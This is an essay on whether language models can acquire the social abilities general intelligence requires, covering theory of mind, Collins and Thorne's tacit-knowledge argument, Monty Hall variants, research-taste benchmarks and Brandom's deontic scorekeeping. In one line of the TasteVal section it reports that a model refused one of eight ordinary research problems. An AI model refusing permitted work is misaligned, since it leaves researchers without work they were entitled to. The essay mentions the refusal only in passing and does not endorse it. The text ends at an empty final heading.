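# Can language models acquire the social abilities that general intelligence requires?

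## What the question means: general intelligence, social abilities and language models

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches people across the whole range of cognitive tasks. Several companies hope to build one out of language models, which are neural networks that developers train to predict text and then train further to answer, reason and act. Some philosophers, sociologists and AI researchers think this cannot work, for reasons that have to do with other people. In its simplest form the argument runs:

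1. General intelligence requires social abilities.
2. Language models lack social abilities and cannot gain them by further training.
3. So language models will not become AGI.

Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise, and many people accept only one of the two. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Academically intelligent LLMs are not necessarily socially intelligent*, call social intelligence an "indispensable milestone" on the path to AGI, but they built a test of it in the hope that models would improve. *Do Large Language Models Understand Us?* also treats much of intelligence as social, and suggests that learning complex sequences and interacting with others may be enough to produce general intelligence.

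Others defend the premise that models fall short. Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse Where's the Intelligence?*, start from how physicists decide which fringe papers to ignore. The physicists rely largely on unwritten knowledge built up by talking within closed groups of experts, while a model learns mainly from what people write down. Tiehen, in *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts*, argues that models cannot learn causal relations, so they cannot understand minds and therefore cannot perform acts such as promising. Landgrebe and Smith (2025), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, also deny that machines will master social interaction, though their main reason for thinking AGI impossible is mathematical.

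The premise about models is that they lack an ability and that no further training could supply it. A failed test shows that one model lacked the ability when it was tested, but supporting the claim about further training requires an argument about what training is or what the ability is.

### Three social abilities

**Theory of mind** is the ability to work out what others believe, want and intend, and to use this to predict or influence what they do. For example, if a friend arrives at a formal dinner dressed as a vampire, you infer that she thought it was a costume party, and you can guess that she would like to borrow a jacket.

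Psychologists look for this ability with false-belief tests, which are stories about someone who is mistaken. In the best-known version, which Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith ran in 1985, an experimenter acts out a scene with two dolls. Sally puts a marble in her basket and goes for a walk. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to her own box. Sally comes back, and the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for her marble. The right answer is the basket, because Sally does not know the marble was moved. If the marble had stayed in the basket, a child could answer correctly by pointing to it, without thinking about Sally. In the 1985 study, 23 of the 27 children without a diagnosis chose the basket, as did 12 of the 14 children with Down syndrome, but only 4 of the 20 autistic children did. Children under four mostly choose the box.

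Beliefs about beliefs can be nested, and so can intentions. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (Ward, 2025) cites the philosopher Paul Grice's account of meaning, in which a speaker intends the hearer to recognise that the speaker intends the hearer to respond. On that account, even someone who asks "Could you pass the salt?" intends the hearer to recognise an intention, and a speaker without theory of mind could not communicate in the full sense.

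Researchers disagree about how strictly to define theory of mind. *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (2026), a study of an older OpenAI model, uses the term only for a coherent and consistent causal model of how mental states lead to behaviour, and says that later models may become increasingly socially proficient without acquiring one. Under this definition, a model could pass the Sally-Anne test and still lack a theory of mind. The definition above is looser and depends only on what a system can work out and predict.

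A **shared commitment** is one that two or more parties make together and that none may drop without owing the others an explanation. *A Simple Theory of Acting Together*, by the philosopher Margaret Gilbert (2022), gives the example of José and Marta, who are walking to the bank together. If José suddenly stops, Marta can demand an explanation and rebuke him, while a bystander has no obvious standing to do so. José also cannot simply announce that he is going home. He needs Marta's agreement, unless they understood from the start that either could leave at will.

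Two people can want the same thing without having a joint goal. In Gilbert's *Walking Together* (1990), Jack and Sue each want to go on walking beside the other. Even if each knows what the other wants, and both have said so aloud, Sue has no right to call Jack back if he draws ahead, though she may think him foolish or inconsiderate. She gains that right through a short exchange in which Jack asks whether he may join her and Sue answers that she would like some company. Each has then openly shown readiness to take up the goal jointly, and from then on neither can cancel it alone.

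In Gilbert's view, the obligation is not moral, since people can jointly commit to something wicked. It also does not depend on what anyone privately wants. Even if José plans to fake a bad knee so that they never reach the bank, he still owes Marta the walk. So finding the right goal inside a machine would not show whether it shares a commitment with anyone.

**Epistemic responsibility** means answering for one's claims, which involves having grounds for them, admitting ignorance, responding to challenges and withdrawing claims that prove wrong. Suppose a colleague tells you that the last train leaves at 11:40. If you ask how she knows, she either points to the timetable or admits that she was guessing. If the train turns out to have left earlier, she takes the claim back, and you trust her a little less about trains. A printed timetable can also be wrong, but passengers complain to the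 railway because a timetable can't answer for its errors.

Shared commitment and epistemic responsibility both involve behavior that an observer can check. An agent (a language model set up to pursue a task over many steps with tools) may finish its part of a job, warn others before it stops, cite its sources and correct its errors. Whether it *owes* anyone these things depends on its normative status, a standing such as being bound by a promise or entitled to a claim, which exists because members of a practice hold one another to it. *Meta Reflection, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI* calls it "mere conformance" when a system follows a norm without being committed to it. If such a system breaks the norm, it is incompetent but not blameworthy.

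### What "requires" can mean

The premise that general intelligence requires social abilities sounds like one claim. People use it to make at least three.

The *developmental claim* is that general intelligence can arise only through social life. Its support comes from natural history. Duéñez-Guzmán and Sadedin (2023) draw on evidence from behaviour, neuroscience and evolution that natural intelligence emerged in networks of interacting agents. Tomasello (2025), in *How to make artificial agents more like natural agents*, describes a series of increasingly complex kinds of agency that ends with humans acting jointly through language. This is evidence about how intelligence did arise. Showing that it must arise this way takes a further argument, since flight also arose in living bodies, yet aircraft fly without them. Duéñez-Guzmán and Sadedin conclude only that the findings suggest limits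 on which algorithms will work.

The *performance claim* is that some tasks within general intelligence cannot be done without social abilities. Xu and colleagues have this claim in mind when they mention home tutors, household robots and machines that must work together on a common problem. A tutor who cannot tell what a pupil has misunderstood will teach badly. Experiments can address this claim most directly, because they can measure whether tutoring works.

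According to the *status claim*, nothing counts as thinking, asserting or knowing unless others can hold it to account. Fenoglio (2026) makes this claim most clearly in *Asymmetric Communication*, arguing that to undertake a commitment is to occupy a place in a practice where others can challenge you, sanction you and withdraw your entitlements. On this view, a system cannot gain such a place by behaving well or becoming more capable. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give an artificial system one.

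These can differ greatly. Suppose a furniture company lets an agent buy its timber. The agent reads the supplier's emails, works out that the supplier needs cash before the end of the quarter, and gets a discount by offering early payment. A good human buyer would have done no better. For this task, the agent has whatever social ability the performance claim requires.

When the payment fails to arrive, the supplier writes to the furniture company and, if necessary, sues it, since suing the agent would be pointless. *Norm Participation Grounds Language* (2022) argues more generally that organisations which deploy such systems must take responsibility for the systems' "commitments", because a system cannot "suffer the consequences". A human buyer also signs on the company's behalf, and the company would owe the money in that case too, but she would have to answer for her part in it to her employer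 and perhaps to a court. The agent negotiates well but fails the status claim because it cannot be held to account in this way.

The reverse can happen too, since a person who bargains badly still owes what he signed for. The law can treat corporations and states as persons, as Ward points out, without requiring them to bargain well. A legislature could in principle do the same for a program with little intelligence, although *Tool or Colleague?* notes that later EU proposals left out an earlier idea of "electronic personhood".

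The timber agent learned to bargain from text and training exercises, without living among timber merchants. Defenders of the developmental claim must therefore accept either that bargaining, at least, does not require a social upbringing, or that learning from an enormous record of human social life counts as one.

The claims differ in what they require of developers. If the developmental claim is true, developers need to change how their systems learn. If only the performance claim is true, they need better results on social tasks, which their existing methods might deliver. If the status claim is true, engineering alone won't be enough, because what is missing is a certain kind of treatment by people.

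### How developers make a language model

The premise that models cannot gain social abilities by further training depends on what the training consists of, and this has changed.

Training a language model begins with text prediction. Developers take a very large body of text, split it into tokens (words or pieces of words) and have the network assign a probability to every possible next token. The penalty for each prediction is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is about 0.69 when *p* is 0.5 and about 4.6 when *p* is 0.01. An algorithm then adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, to lower the average penalty, and repeats this an enormous number of times. The procedure contains no explicit rules about minds or promises, but when the text is the Sally-Anne story up to "Sally looks for her marble in the",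 the network gets a lower penalty if it gives "basket" a higher probability. It could do this by tracking what Sally knows or because the story appeared in its earlier training text, and much of the later dispute over test results is about which explanation is right.

Training on human preferences comes next. According to an older account in Communications of the ACM, a large team of people scores the model's answers to sample questions, and a second network learns to predict those scores. Developers then adjust the model to give answers that the second network rates highly. The effects on social ability seem mixed. Ward cites work by van Duijn and colleagues, who found that tuning models to follow instructions improved their results on theory-of-mind tests, perhaps because it rewards cooperative communication. Xu and colleagues suspected that the same stage did harm. The models they tested,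 all now old, tended to recommend tolerance towards someone who had hurt you, however badly.

Developers also use reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. The model makes many attempts at a mathematics problem with a known answer, or at a program that has to pass a set of tests. Software marks the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Because no human has to judge the attempts, this training can run for a long time, and it teaches a model to work through long problems and notice its own errors. Some social tasks can be marked this way, such as a negotiation game with a score. It is much harder to write a program that checks whether an apology was good enough, or whether Marta was right to be annoyed.

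Finally, developers turn the model into an agent by wrapping it in software that lets it issue commands, such as a web search or an edit to a file, and returns the results to it as text. Its memory is usually a set of notes that the software saves and shows to the model later. The weights generally stay fixed while people use the system, so if a user corrects an agent on Monday, the correction lasts until Tuesday only if it went into the notes. An agent therefore learns less from correction than a new employee does, though how much less depends on how good the notes are.

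"Scaling" once meant more text, a bigger network and more computing power for text prediction. It now also covers more reinforcement learning, more computation when the model answers, and more agents. *Unlocking the Wisdom of Large Language Models* (2024) distinguishes scaling in training, where costs rise steeply and accuracy gains diminish, from scaling at inference, where a model writes out more reasoning before it answers and costs grow in line with the length of that reasoning. Running many agents together was still a research suggestion in *Igniting Language Intelligence* (2023). That paper listed computing costs as an obstacle and raised the possibility that a single agent might gain new abilities by communicating with others.

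Many past objections to language models, and some current ones, concern text prediction. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that scale gives a model "coverage and interpolation, not epistemic access", because the model learns how language behaves and forms no beliefs about what is true. This is a serious objection to a network that has only ever predicted text, but it needs restating for an agent that looks up the timetable, runs the code and finds out that it was wrong. Fenoglio's objection doesn't need restating, because it doesn't depend on how the system was trained.

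### Which general intelligence?

There is no agreed definition of AGI, and how much social ability matters depends largely on which definition is used. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, sort the definitions by what their proposers value. OpenAI's charter describes systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work", which requires social ability to the extent that paid work involves dealing with people. Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar propose that a system turn $100,000 into $1,000,000 within months, which would probably require it to persuade people and have somebody to sign the contracts. Steve Wozniak's test is to walk into an average American home and make coffee, which hardly requires theory of mind. Google DeepMind researchers prefer to measure what a system can do, regardless of how it does it, which rules out any requirement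 that it developed among others. The psychologist Alison Gopnik, quoted in *Language Models* (2023), says "there's no such thing as general intelligence, natural or artificial".

If AGI means matching people across the whole range of cognitive tasks, then one of those tasks is predicting where Sally will look in a false-belief test. General intelligence therefore requires theory of mind almost by definition, and the argument has to be about whether models lack it. The same definition doesn't require normative status, because being liable for a debt is not a cognitive task. A system could match people at every cognitive task without anyone holding it accountable for anything. A critic who would still refuse to call that system generally intelligent is using a different definition of AGI, one that includes accountability, and needs to defend that definition.

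## The view that intelligence belongs to communities, which models have not joined

Harry Collins, a sociologist who has spent 45 years among the physicists who look for gravitational waves, thinks AI researchers have been looking for intelligence in the wrong place. "It's human society that is the locus of human intelligence," he told Justin Richards in an interview about his book *Artifictional Intelligence*. On his account, the brain matters, but it mostly draws knowledge from the groups around it. You can recognise a cricket bat because you live in a society that has cricket, and the same brain brought up without cricket would not know what the bat was.

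Groups pass this knowledge on by socialisation, in which a newcomer lives among the members, who correct the newcomer's mistakes. Collins (2024), in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, divides the process into three stages. A child learns to speak and picks up its first moral ideas in the family. School adds written language and more specialised skills, and a university or an apprenticeship then brings the person into a profession. A language model starts partway through the second stage, with writing, and it reads every group's writing at once. Collins speculates that children first get the idea of truth from consistency, such as their parents calling a rattle a rattle every time. The internet lacks this consistency, because people there disagree about nearly everything and a crank's page looks much like anyone else's.

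This argument doesn't depend on whether machines are conscious. Collins imagines a newborn who can miraculously read and who gets the whole internet instead of a family. He thinks the baby, though conscious, would not form a stable picture of the world either, because nobody tells it what to read or whom to trust.

Models often distinguish scientific consensus from fringe claims. When Collins and Thorne asked several models in spring 2025 whether vaccines cause autism, all of them said no. Collins and Thorne explain that scientists had settled the question in print, and that developers may also have corrected the models after the text-prediction stage, which Collins calls retrospective socialisation. Under either explanation, the models relied on people to judge which claims were credible.

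A learner does not have to do everything the group does, either. *Deep Learning and the Sociology of Human-Level Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2020) recounts how Collins, who is not a physicist, took part in an imitation game, a version of the Turing test played between people. Gravitational-wave physicists could not tell him from a colleague. He had learned to pass by talking with them. If immersion in a group's language can teach that much, a machine that handles language is a better candidate for membership than one that follows rules its programmers wrote, and Collins agrees.

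### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Some know-how is unwritten only because nobody has yet worked out what to write. Collins calls this *relational tacit knowledge*, and Collins and Thorne illustrate it with the TEA-laser, a pulsed, high-voltage carbon dioxide laser. In the early days, many scientists tried to build one from circuit diagrams. The design included a capacitor about the size of a car battery, so they naturally stood it on the bench and ran a lead up to the top electrode, but the laser did not work. Groups with a working laser mounted the capacitor upside down in a metal frame just above the electrode. This kept the lead short, which lowered its inductance, or its resistance to sudden changes in current. A visitor who copied the frame might get a working laser without knowing anything about inductance. The builders came to describe the difference in terms of inductance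 only later, and then anyone could read about it.

So relational knowledge does get published, and a model can learn it by reading. But while a science is advancing, its members keep producing more of this knowledge, so anyone who only reads their work is always somewhat behind them.

*Collective tacit knowledge* is know-how that belongs to a group and that people acquire only through socialisation. It is hard to write down because the right thing to do changes with the setting. Collins and Martin Kusch distinguished *mimeomorphic* actions, which people can repeat by making the same movements, from *polimorphic* ones, which people have to vary to suit the occasion. A salute is mimeomorphic, so a machine could copy it by repeating the soldier's arm movement. A greeting is polimorphic, and someone who greets everyone in exactly the same way will come across as joking, hostile, mad or foreign.

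Science requires both kinds. Collins and Thorne call some sciences "hypernormal" and give molecular biology as their example. Researchers in these sciences agree so fully by the end of a PhD that progress consists of solving large numbers of set puzzles. Collins and Thorne see no reason why machines should not make valuable contributions there. In most fields, though, researchers still have to judge which ideas deserve their time.

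### Eight reasons to ignore a paper

Collins once sent a small group of gravitational-wave physicists a paper by a physics professor. It argued that the standard instruments, which send laser light along evacuated tubes, could not do their job. The paper looked respectable. "This man knows how to write a scientific paper," one of the physicists remarked. They chose not to study it further, and Collins drew up eight reasons from their answers and his own knowledge of the field:

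1. Their training had directed their attention elsewhere.
2. The style was wrong in ways that are hard to spell out.
3. They had never heard of the journal.
4. They had never heard of the author.
5. They had never come across this article or a similar one by the same author.
6. The author had accomplished little in science.
7. The journal and the paper drew on an incestuous circle of authors and citations.
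8. It was a typical cranky attack on relativity, and such attacks were past their sell-by date.

The first reason is Collins's own, and the physicists supplied the rest. Counting self-citations might capture the seventh, but it is hard to know where to set the limit, and Collins and Thorne wonder whether their own paper would pass. They class the other judgements as tacit, which seems too strong for some of them, since an agent with a search engine can look up what an author has achieved. "I've never heard of him" is harder to replace. It is informative only from someone who would have heard of him if he were established in the field, such as a physicist who has attended conferences for twenty years. A model lacks this selective exposure because its training data includes the work of cranks along with everyone else's.

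Collins and Thorne accept that the statistics of written text might lead a model to similar verdicts, but they worry that it would then dismiss every new idea, because a new idea starts with almost no text in its favour. Physicists make exceptions, as they did when they seriously considered Joe Weber's claim that his kind of detector was orders of magnitude more sensitive than anyone had believed. Collins and Thorne note that physicists are more likely to do this for someone who has earned the community's respect. Their argument is plausible, but Collins and Thorne did not test it by giving a model the fringe paper or Weber's claim.

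### Monty Hall after the apocalypse

They did run an experiment on the Monty Hall puzzle. In the puzzle, a contestant chooses one of three boxes, one holding a car and the other two holding goats. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another box to reveal a goat and offers the contestant the chance to switch. The first choice still has a 1/3 chance of holding the car, so the other closed box has a 2/3 chance and the contestant should switch.

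In 2023 Colin Fraser gave ChatGPT a version of the Monty Hall problem in which the doors were made of glass. The contestant could see the car, but ChatGPT still gave the standard answer, which is to switch doors. About a year later it answered correctly. Collins and Thorne presume that the model picked up the answer from online discussion of Fraser's version, or that developers put it in by hand.

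To test this, they needed a twist that nobody had discussed. In late April 2025 they gave 20 models the ordinary puzzle, except that the players were the few survivors of an apocalypse. All 20 advised the contestant to change boxes, and none considered that a survivor might prefer the goat. Seven mentioned the apocalypse, and Claude explained that the maths was the same even with limited resources.

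Fourteen people answered the same question after Collins and Thorne had explained the original puzzle to them. The experimenters discarded four replies, two because they gave no reasons and two because they got stuck disputing the standard solution. All ten of the others raised the possibility that a goat would be worth more than a car, often because of its milk or meat. One wrote, "It's about context, innit?" A contestant who wants a goat should keep the first box, which has a 2/3 chance of holding one, because the other closed box has only a 1/3 chance. Another person asked for the open box, which guaranteed a goat because it was already in view.

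The four discarded replies don't explain the gap, because even if all of them count as failures, ten of the 14 people saw the point and no model did. The procedure may have helped the people a little, since someone who has just heard the standard solution has reason to wonder why the question is being asked again with an apocalypse added. The models are also old by now.

Collins and Thorne suggest that the models showed "overshadowing", in which people have written so much about a puzzle that models give the standard answer and overlook the details of a new version. They borrow two more examples from Nikhil Anand. GPT-4o gave a 50% chance of survival to a cat that was already dead when it went into Schrödinger's box. It also proposed a complicated series of river crossings for a farmer who had only one goat and could have taken it straight across.

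They forecast that models would handle the apocalypse puzzle correctly in a year or two, once people had discussed the paper, or sooner if developers stepped in. They do not deny that better architecture, scale and training improve models, but they attribute sudden improvements on particular kinds of problem to what people have written in the meantime or to corrections by developers. They conclude that models' success on one puzzle has no bearing on whether they will solve the next new one.

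The forecast can't show whether they are right, because anyone who thinks models are learning to reason would make the same forecast. A better test would give every generation of models problems that are new to all of them, and check whether later models fail as often as earlier ones. Collins and Thorne have run one round of such a test, and they also report an anecdote that counts against their view. After ChatGPT had learned to deal with glass doors, Collins tried opaque doors and goats that defecated on their way into the boxes. ChatGPT handled this version perfectly. Presumably few people had written about it, and Collins and Thorne admit that they don't know how ChatGPT succeeded.

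In June 2026 the same research programme classified 13 kinds of model failure, which it traced mainly to where models get their information. Three are failures of reflexivity, which for people means assessing your own expertise before you claim to know something. Four arise in how models interact with people, and six are simple technical mistakes. The programme gives an example of each, which shows that these failures happen but not how often, or whether they still occur in newer models.

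### Proofs that nobody had written

Collins and Thorne grant that models are at least as good as PhD students at reviewing literature, but deny that they are any good at the original thought a PhD also requires. This view is close to the claim that models are a cultural technology like the library. They write that models fail when people ask a new kind of question that the written record does not discuss. The journal *Synthese* accepted their paper in February 2026, and two results from that autumn are hard to reconcile with it.

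The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a smooth flow can "blow up", meaning that its speed becomes infinite. On 8 September OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that this can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, 2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of Buckmaster's unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work, and says that Buckmaster's prompts to its coding tool over the previous two months could not have influenced its model. In November Buckmaster and Alpöge released their own proof of blowup without any outside force, which also relied heavily on AI.

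The dispute is about whether the agents relied on word of mouth among experts, the channel that interests Collins. If Buckmaster is right, they built on an important idea that a few experts had shared this way before it was in print. If OpenAI is right, they needed no such help. In both cases, the agents produced a proof that was not in the literature.

An AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture is harder to reconcile with Collins's view. The conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, even slightly beating the standard approximations is NP-hard. Roughly, this means that no fast method can do it unless fast methods also exist for many other problems that seem to lack them. OpenAI released the proof on 6 October, with a version for Lean, a program that checks proofs. In *The Mathocalypse*, Scott Aaronson (2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked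 on the conjecture for years, said the proof contains a completely new construction.

Collins and Thorne can reply with their claim that where computers do contribute new knowledge, the field must be close to hypernormal. Mathematics fits this in one respect, because a program can check every step of a proof. A correct proof is still a proof if its author and journal are unknown, so most of the physicists' eight reasons would be irrelevant.

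Mathematics fits the hypernormal category badly in another respect. Hypernormal work is supposed to need time and resources but not creativity, which seems wrong for a construction that specialists had missed for years. And if a field counts as hypernormal whenever a machine succeeds in it, the claim is empty. Collins's argument would be better without the point about creativity, keeping only the one about checking. The claim would then be that machines can do original work where anyone can verify the result without consulting the community, and should struggle where only the community can judge.

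### Two tests of research judgement

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) studied a field of the second sort, AI safety research. It often concerns risks from systems that don't exist yet, so there may be no way to verify whether a proposal was a good idea. They had a Claude model write 135 research proposals, and recruited ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience to score them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal alone, then split into pairs, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. In the final test, a model has to pick the higher-scored proposal in each of 92 pairs. For each pair, a researcher who felt strongly confident after discussion had scored one proposal at least two points above the other.

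Other experienced researchers agree with these verdicts an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and the others did no better than chance. Sarah Wang (2026) reran the test in November and reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...* that two newer models scored near chance and one below it. With only 92 pairs, a model that guessed at random would usually score between 40% and 60%, so small differences between models mean little.

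Part of the trouble resembles overshadowing. Each proposal responded to a question, such as why defences that do well on benchmarks fail in practice. The instructions told both people and models not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question, but the models still gave that a lot of weight. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on pairs of proposals that shared the same question, though there were only 18 such pairs. Swapping the order of two proposals could also shift a model's stated probabilities by up to 25 points.

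The human results bear on Collins's theory too. Before any discussion, the researchers agreed with one another 53% of the time, which is close to chance. After discussion, those who were strongly confident agreed 68% of the time with researchers in the other pair, whom they had not talked to. We would expect this if conversation in small groups brings out a community's shared judgement. But the 68% comes from only 65 comparisons, and agreement across all the judgements made after discussion was 49%. AI safety may also be too young a field to have much collective knowledge that a model could lack. In the online discussion of *TASTE*, one reader objected that people had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and the model had used very little computation, too little for either to form a considered opinion.

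Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) got a very different result in *TasteVal*. They had models design experiments for eight machine learning problems, such as choosing training data and predicting human preferences. The same separate coding agent ran the experiments and reported back in every attempt, so a model's own programming skill made no difference. Each attempt had 40 hours of computing on a single H100 chip. Twenty-four human experts, who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford, used the same coding agent and had the same computing budget. Jaffe and Sherburn compared the models with the best human attempt on each problem.

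The main measure is the computing time the expert needed to reach a given score divided by the time the model needed. If the expert takes 40 hours and the model takes 20, the ratio is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37, at about a thirtieth of the cost. It refused one of the eight problems, which made little difference to the comparison.

TasteVal also comes close to testing what the Monty Hall forecast could not, which is whether models improve on problems that nobody has discussed online. Jaffe and Sherburn wrote the problems from scratch and keep them unpublished, yet the ratio rose from 0.03 for GPT-4, released in 2023, to 2.3 for Opus 5.5. Some of that rise may come from a larger literature on machine learning in general, but it can't come from discussions of these particular problems.

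Two differences between TASTE and TasteVal may explain why the same generation of models does so badly on one and so well on the other. The first is the kind of taste they test. *LLMs Don't Have Superhuman Research Taste* separates strategic taste, which is choosing a research goal, from tactical taste, which is choosing how to reach it. TASTE mostly tests strategic taste, whereas in TasteVal the experimenters have already chosen the goal, and the model finds out after every experiment whether it has made progress. The second difference is how answers are scored. TASTE scores a model on its agreement with experts, but a model can do well on TasteVal while disagreeing with every expert, provided its experiments work. TASTE is therefore the closer test of whether a model shares a community's judgement, while TasteVal is the better test of whether the model needs to share that judgement.

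It apparently doesn't for designing experiments, at least when someone else has supplied a clear measure of success. Jaffe and Sherburn tried withholding that measure on four of the problems, and the ratios of the two models they tested fell by roughly half. The drop was not statistically significant with so few problems, and the experts never attempted this harder version. The experts were still better at judging whether a result meant anything. The strongest expert began by measuring how much scores varied between identical runs and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that, while Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

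As for original thought, Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the solutions that models submitted, and it found no component that was new to the literature. The human experts' submissions contained none either, so the result does not support Collins and Thorne. Most of the experts and the better models combined known methods. Perhaps 40 hours on one chip is too little time and computing power to develop a new one.

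### Whether a model could join

In *Artifictional Intelligence*, Collins argued that a machine must take part in human society to reach human-level intelligence, and that processing data about society would never be enough. Baum, in a 2020 review of the book, suspected that fairly limited interaction would do. Most of the AGI experts Baum had surveyed about a decade earlier also thought that a text or voice interface would probably suffice. Baum complained too that the book had little on AI techniques, that about half of its short bibliography was Collins's own work, and that it ranked language above other mental skills without good reason.

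On language, Baum's suspicion has held up better than the book. Collins had argued that deep learning could not master language, and offered Richards the sentence "The trophy would not fit into the suitcase because it was too small" as proof. In Google Translate's French version, "it" referred to the trophy rather than the suitcase. By 2024 Collins granted that models write fluent English brilliantly and learn language in a much more human way than earlier programs did. His criticism had shifted to whether what they write is true, and then, with Thorne, to the frontier of research.

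Collins also leaves open the possibility that models could join a community. The 2024 article suggests that machines which understood speech and recognised objects well enough might acquire the equivalent of a childhood socialisation. Collins and Thorne imagine a model that listens to gravitational-wave physicists and learns from their talk, as Collins did. Like Collins, it would still lack an apprenticeship in physics as a whole, and they think that the exposure has to be structured like a human upbringing. They also think it would be dangerous to let models learn from speech in general, because nobody could control who takes part in it, as scientists do with their own conversations.

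Collins's argument therefore shows at most that reading and after-the-fact correction are not enough for models to gain social abilities, which is a form of the developmental claim. It does not support the premise that models can never gain them. Some of what he asks for may soon be possible. Collins and Thorne count emails and text messages as conversation between people who have got to know one another face to face, and a laboratory could let an agent read the laboratory's messages for a year and then give it the fringe paper.

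## The view that thinking requires being answerable to others

Suppose the agent, after its year of reading the laboratory's messages, dismisses the fringe paper for the same reasons the physicists gave. Collins would have to count that as a good sign. But if the paper turned out to be right, a physicist who had dismissed it would have to explain why, and it is hard to say who would have to do so for the agent. Followers of the American philosopher Robert Brandom hold the status claim, so for them, if nobody can call the agent to account for dismissing the paper, it never made a judgement about it.

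### Keeping score

In *Articulating the Structure of Reasons*, Brandom (2025) explains meaning by starting from reasoning, whereas many theories start from words that stand for things. He holds that the content of a sentence is the part it plays in reasoning, as a premise and a conclusion. Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, explain this with one of his examples. Someone who says that a thing is wholly copper ought to accept that it conducts electricity and deny that it is wholly aluminium. On this view, knowing what "copper" means is knowing what else you have to accept or deny once you have used the word.

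A person can say that something is both wholly copper and wholly aluminium, but ought not to, because nothing can be both. Brandom thinks this kind of "ought" exists only where people hold one another to what they say, which is why he gives meaning a social basis.

On this account, to assert something is to undertake a *commitment*. The speaker becomes responsible for the claim and for whatever follows from it, including consequences she hasn't noticed. *Entitlement* is her right to make the claim, and it depends on her reasons. Someone who asserts a guess has the commitment without the entitlement. People in a conversation keep track of one another's commitments and entitlements, which Brandom calls *deontic scorekeeping* ("deontic" means to do with duties and permissions).

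Suppose Priya and Tom are clearing out a cellar, and Priya says that an old pipe is solid copper. By saying this, she also commits herself to the pipe conducting electricity and, since both of them know what scrap dealers pay, to its selling for the price of copper. Tom holds her to all of this. He has no reason to doubt her, so he lets the claim stand.

Then Tom asks how she knows. Her commitments don't change, but her entitlement to them is in doubt until she answers. She points to the pipe's reddish-brown colour, which is decent evidence, and he is satisfied.

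Next he holds a magnet to the pipe and tells Priya it sticks. Magnets don't stick to copper, so his claim is incompatible with hers. She tries the magnet herself and has to agree. She is still committed to her claim that the pipe is solid copper, because she hasn't taken it back, but she is no longer entitled to it.

Finally she says she was wrong and that the pipe must be copper-coated steel. She also has to withdraw her claim about the price. She can keep her claim about electricity, since steel also conducts, but she now needs a different reason for it.

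| After | Priya is committed to | Priya is entitled to |
|---|---|---|
| the claim | solid copper; conducts electricity; fetches the price of copper | all three, unless someone objects |
| the challenge | the same three | none for the moment, then all three once she mentions the colour |
| the magnet | the same three, and that a magnet sticks to the pipe | only the claim about the magnet |
| the withdrawal | copper-coated steel; a magnet sticks to it; conducts electricity | all three |

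There is no official score, and people's scores can differ. Before Priya tries the magnet, she may suspect that Tom has touched a steel bracket, and then her score differs from his. What follows from a claim also depends on what else a person accepts. From the fact that a berry is red, you can conclude that it is ripe if you think it is a raspberry, but unripe if you think it is a blackberry.

Standing in the game comes from other players. Sparrow and Flenady give Brandom's example of someone who considers himself a good chess player. Whether he has that standing depends on whether the players he respects recognise him as good. If they don't, he ought to reconsider. Recognition has to be mutual, because he gives them the authority to judge him.

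Brandom often uses two examples of speech without understanding. A two-year-old announces that the house is on fire, but she isn't about to grab a toy and run, so she doesn't grasp what she has said. A parrot squawks "That is red!" whenever it sees something red. Because the squawk reliably goes with the colour, you can learn from it that something red is nearby, just as you can from a light sensor. When a person tells you that something is red, you can also use *what she says* as a premise in your own reasoning, and go back to her if it proves false.

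### The testimony gap

Sparrow and Flenady turn this into a short argument. An assertion is an act for which others can hold you responsible. Nobody can hold a machine responsible, so machines don't assert anything, and their outputs are not testimony.

So either a person vouches for the output, and thereby takes on the commitment, or the output gives no one a reason to believe anything. People rarely notice this *testimony gap* because somebody, such as a manufacturer or a regulator, has usually vouched for a machine before they encounter it. The person who vouches remains responsible for the claim. If someone disputes it, "the machine said so" is at best an excuse. To justify the claim, the person would have to give reasons for trusting the machine, but would not need to know how it works inside. Long observation by someone of sound judgement may be enough.

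Sparrow and Flenady think that no one can hold a machine responsible, because responsibility makes sense only for beings that could feel remorse and suffer punishment. They think we tell remorse from irritation by faces, voices and bodies, so we wouldn't know how to check whether a filing cabinet felt remorse. They admit that this is controversial and invite readers to substitute any other reason for denying that machines are responsible.

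Sparrow and Flenady also compare AI outputs to a parrot's squawks, but this comparison is much weaker. The parrot has only one move and can't say what follows from "red", whereas a language model can produce all four of Priya's moves. They anticipate this reply in a footnote, objecting that ChatGPT may report that red things are coloured but can't stop at a red light. That was a fair point about a chatbot. But an agent that reports a failing test and then repairs the program backs up its words with action, which the two-year-old did not do, so the remaining difference is responsibility.

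### Following a rule and merely fitting it

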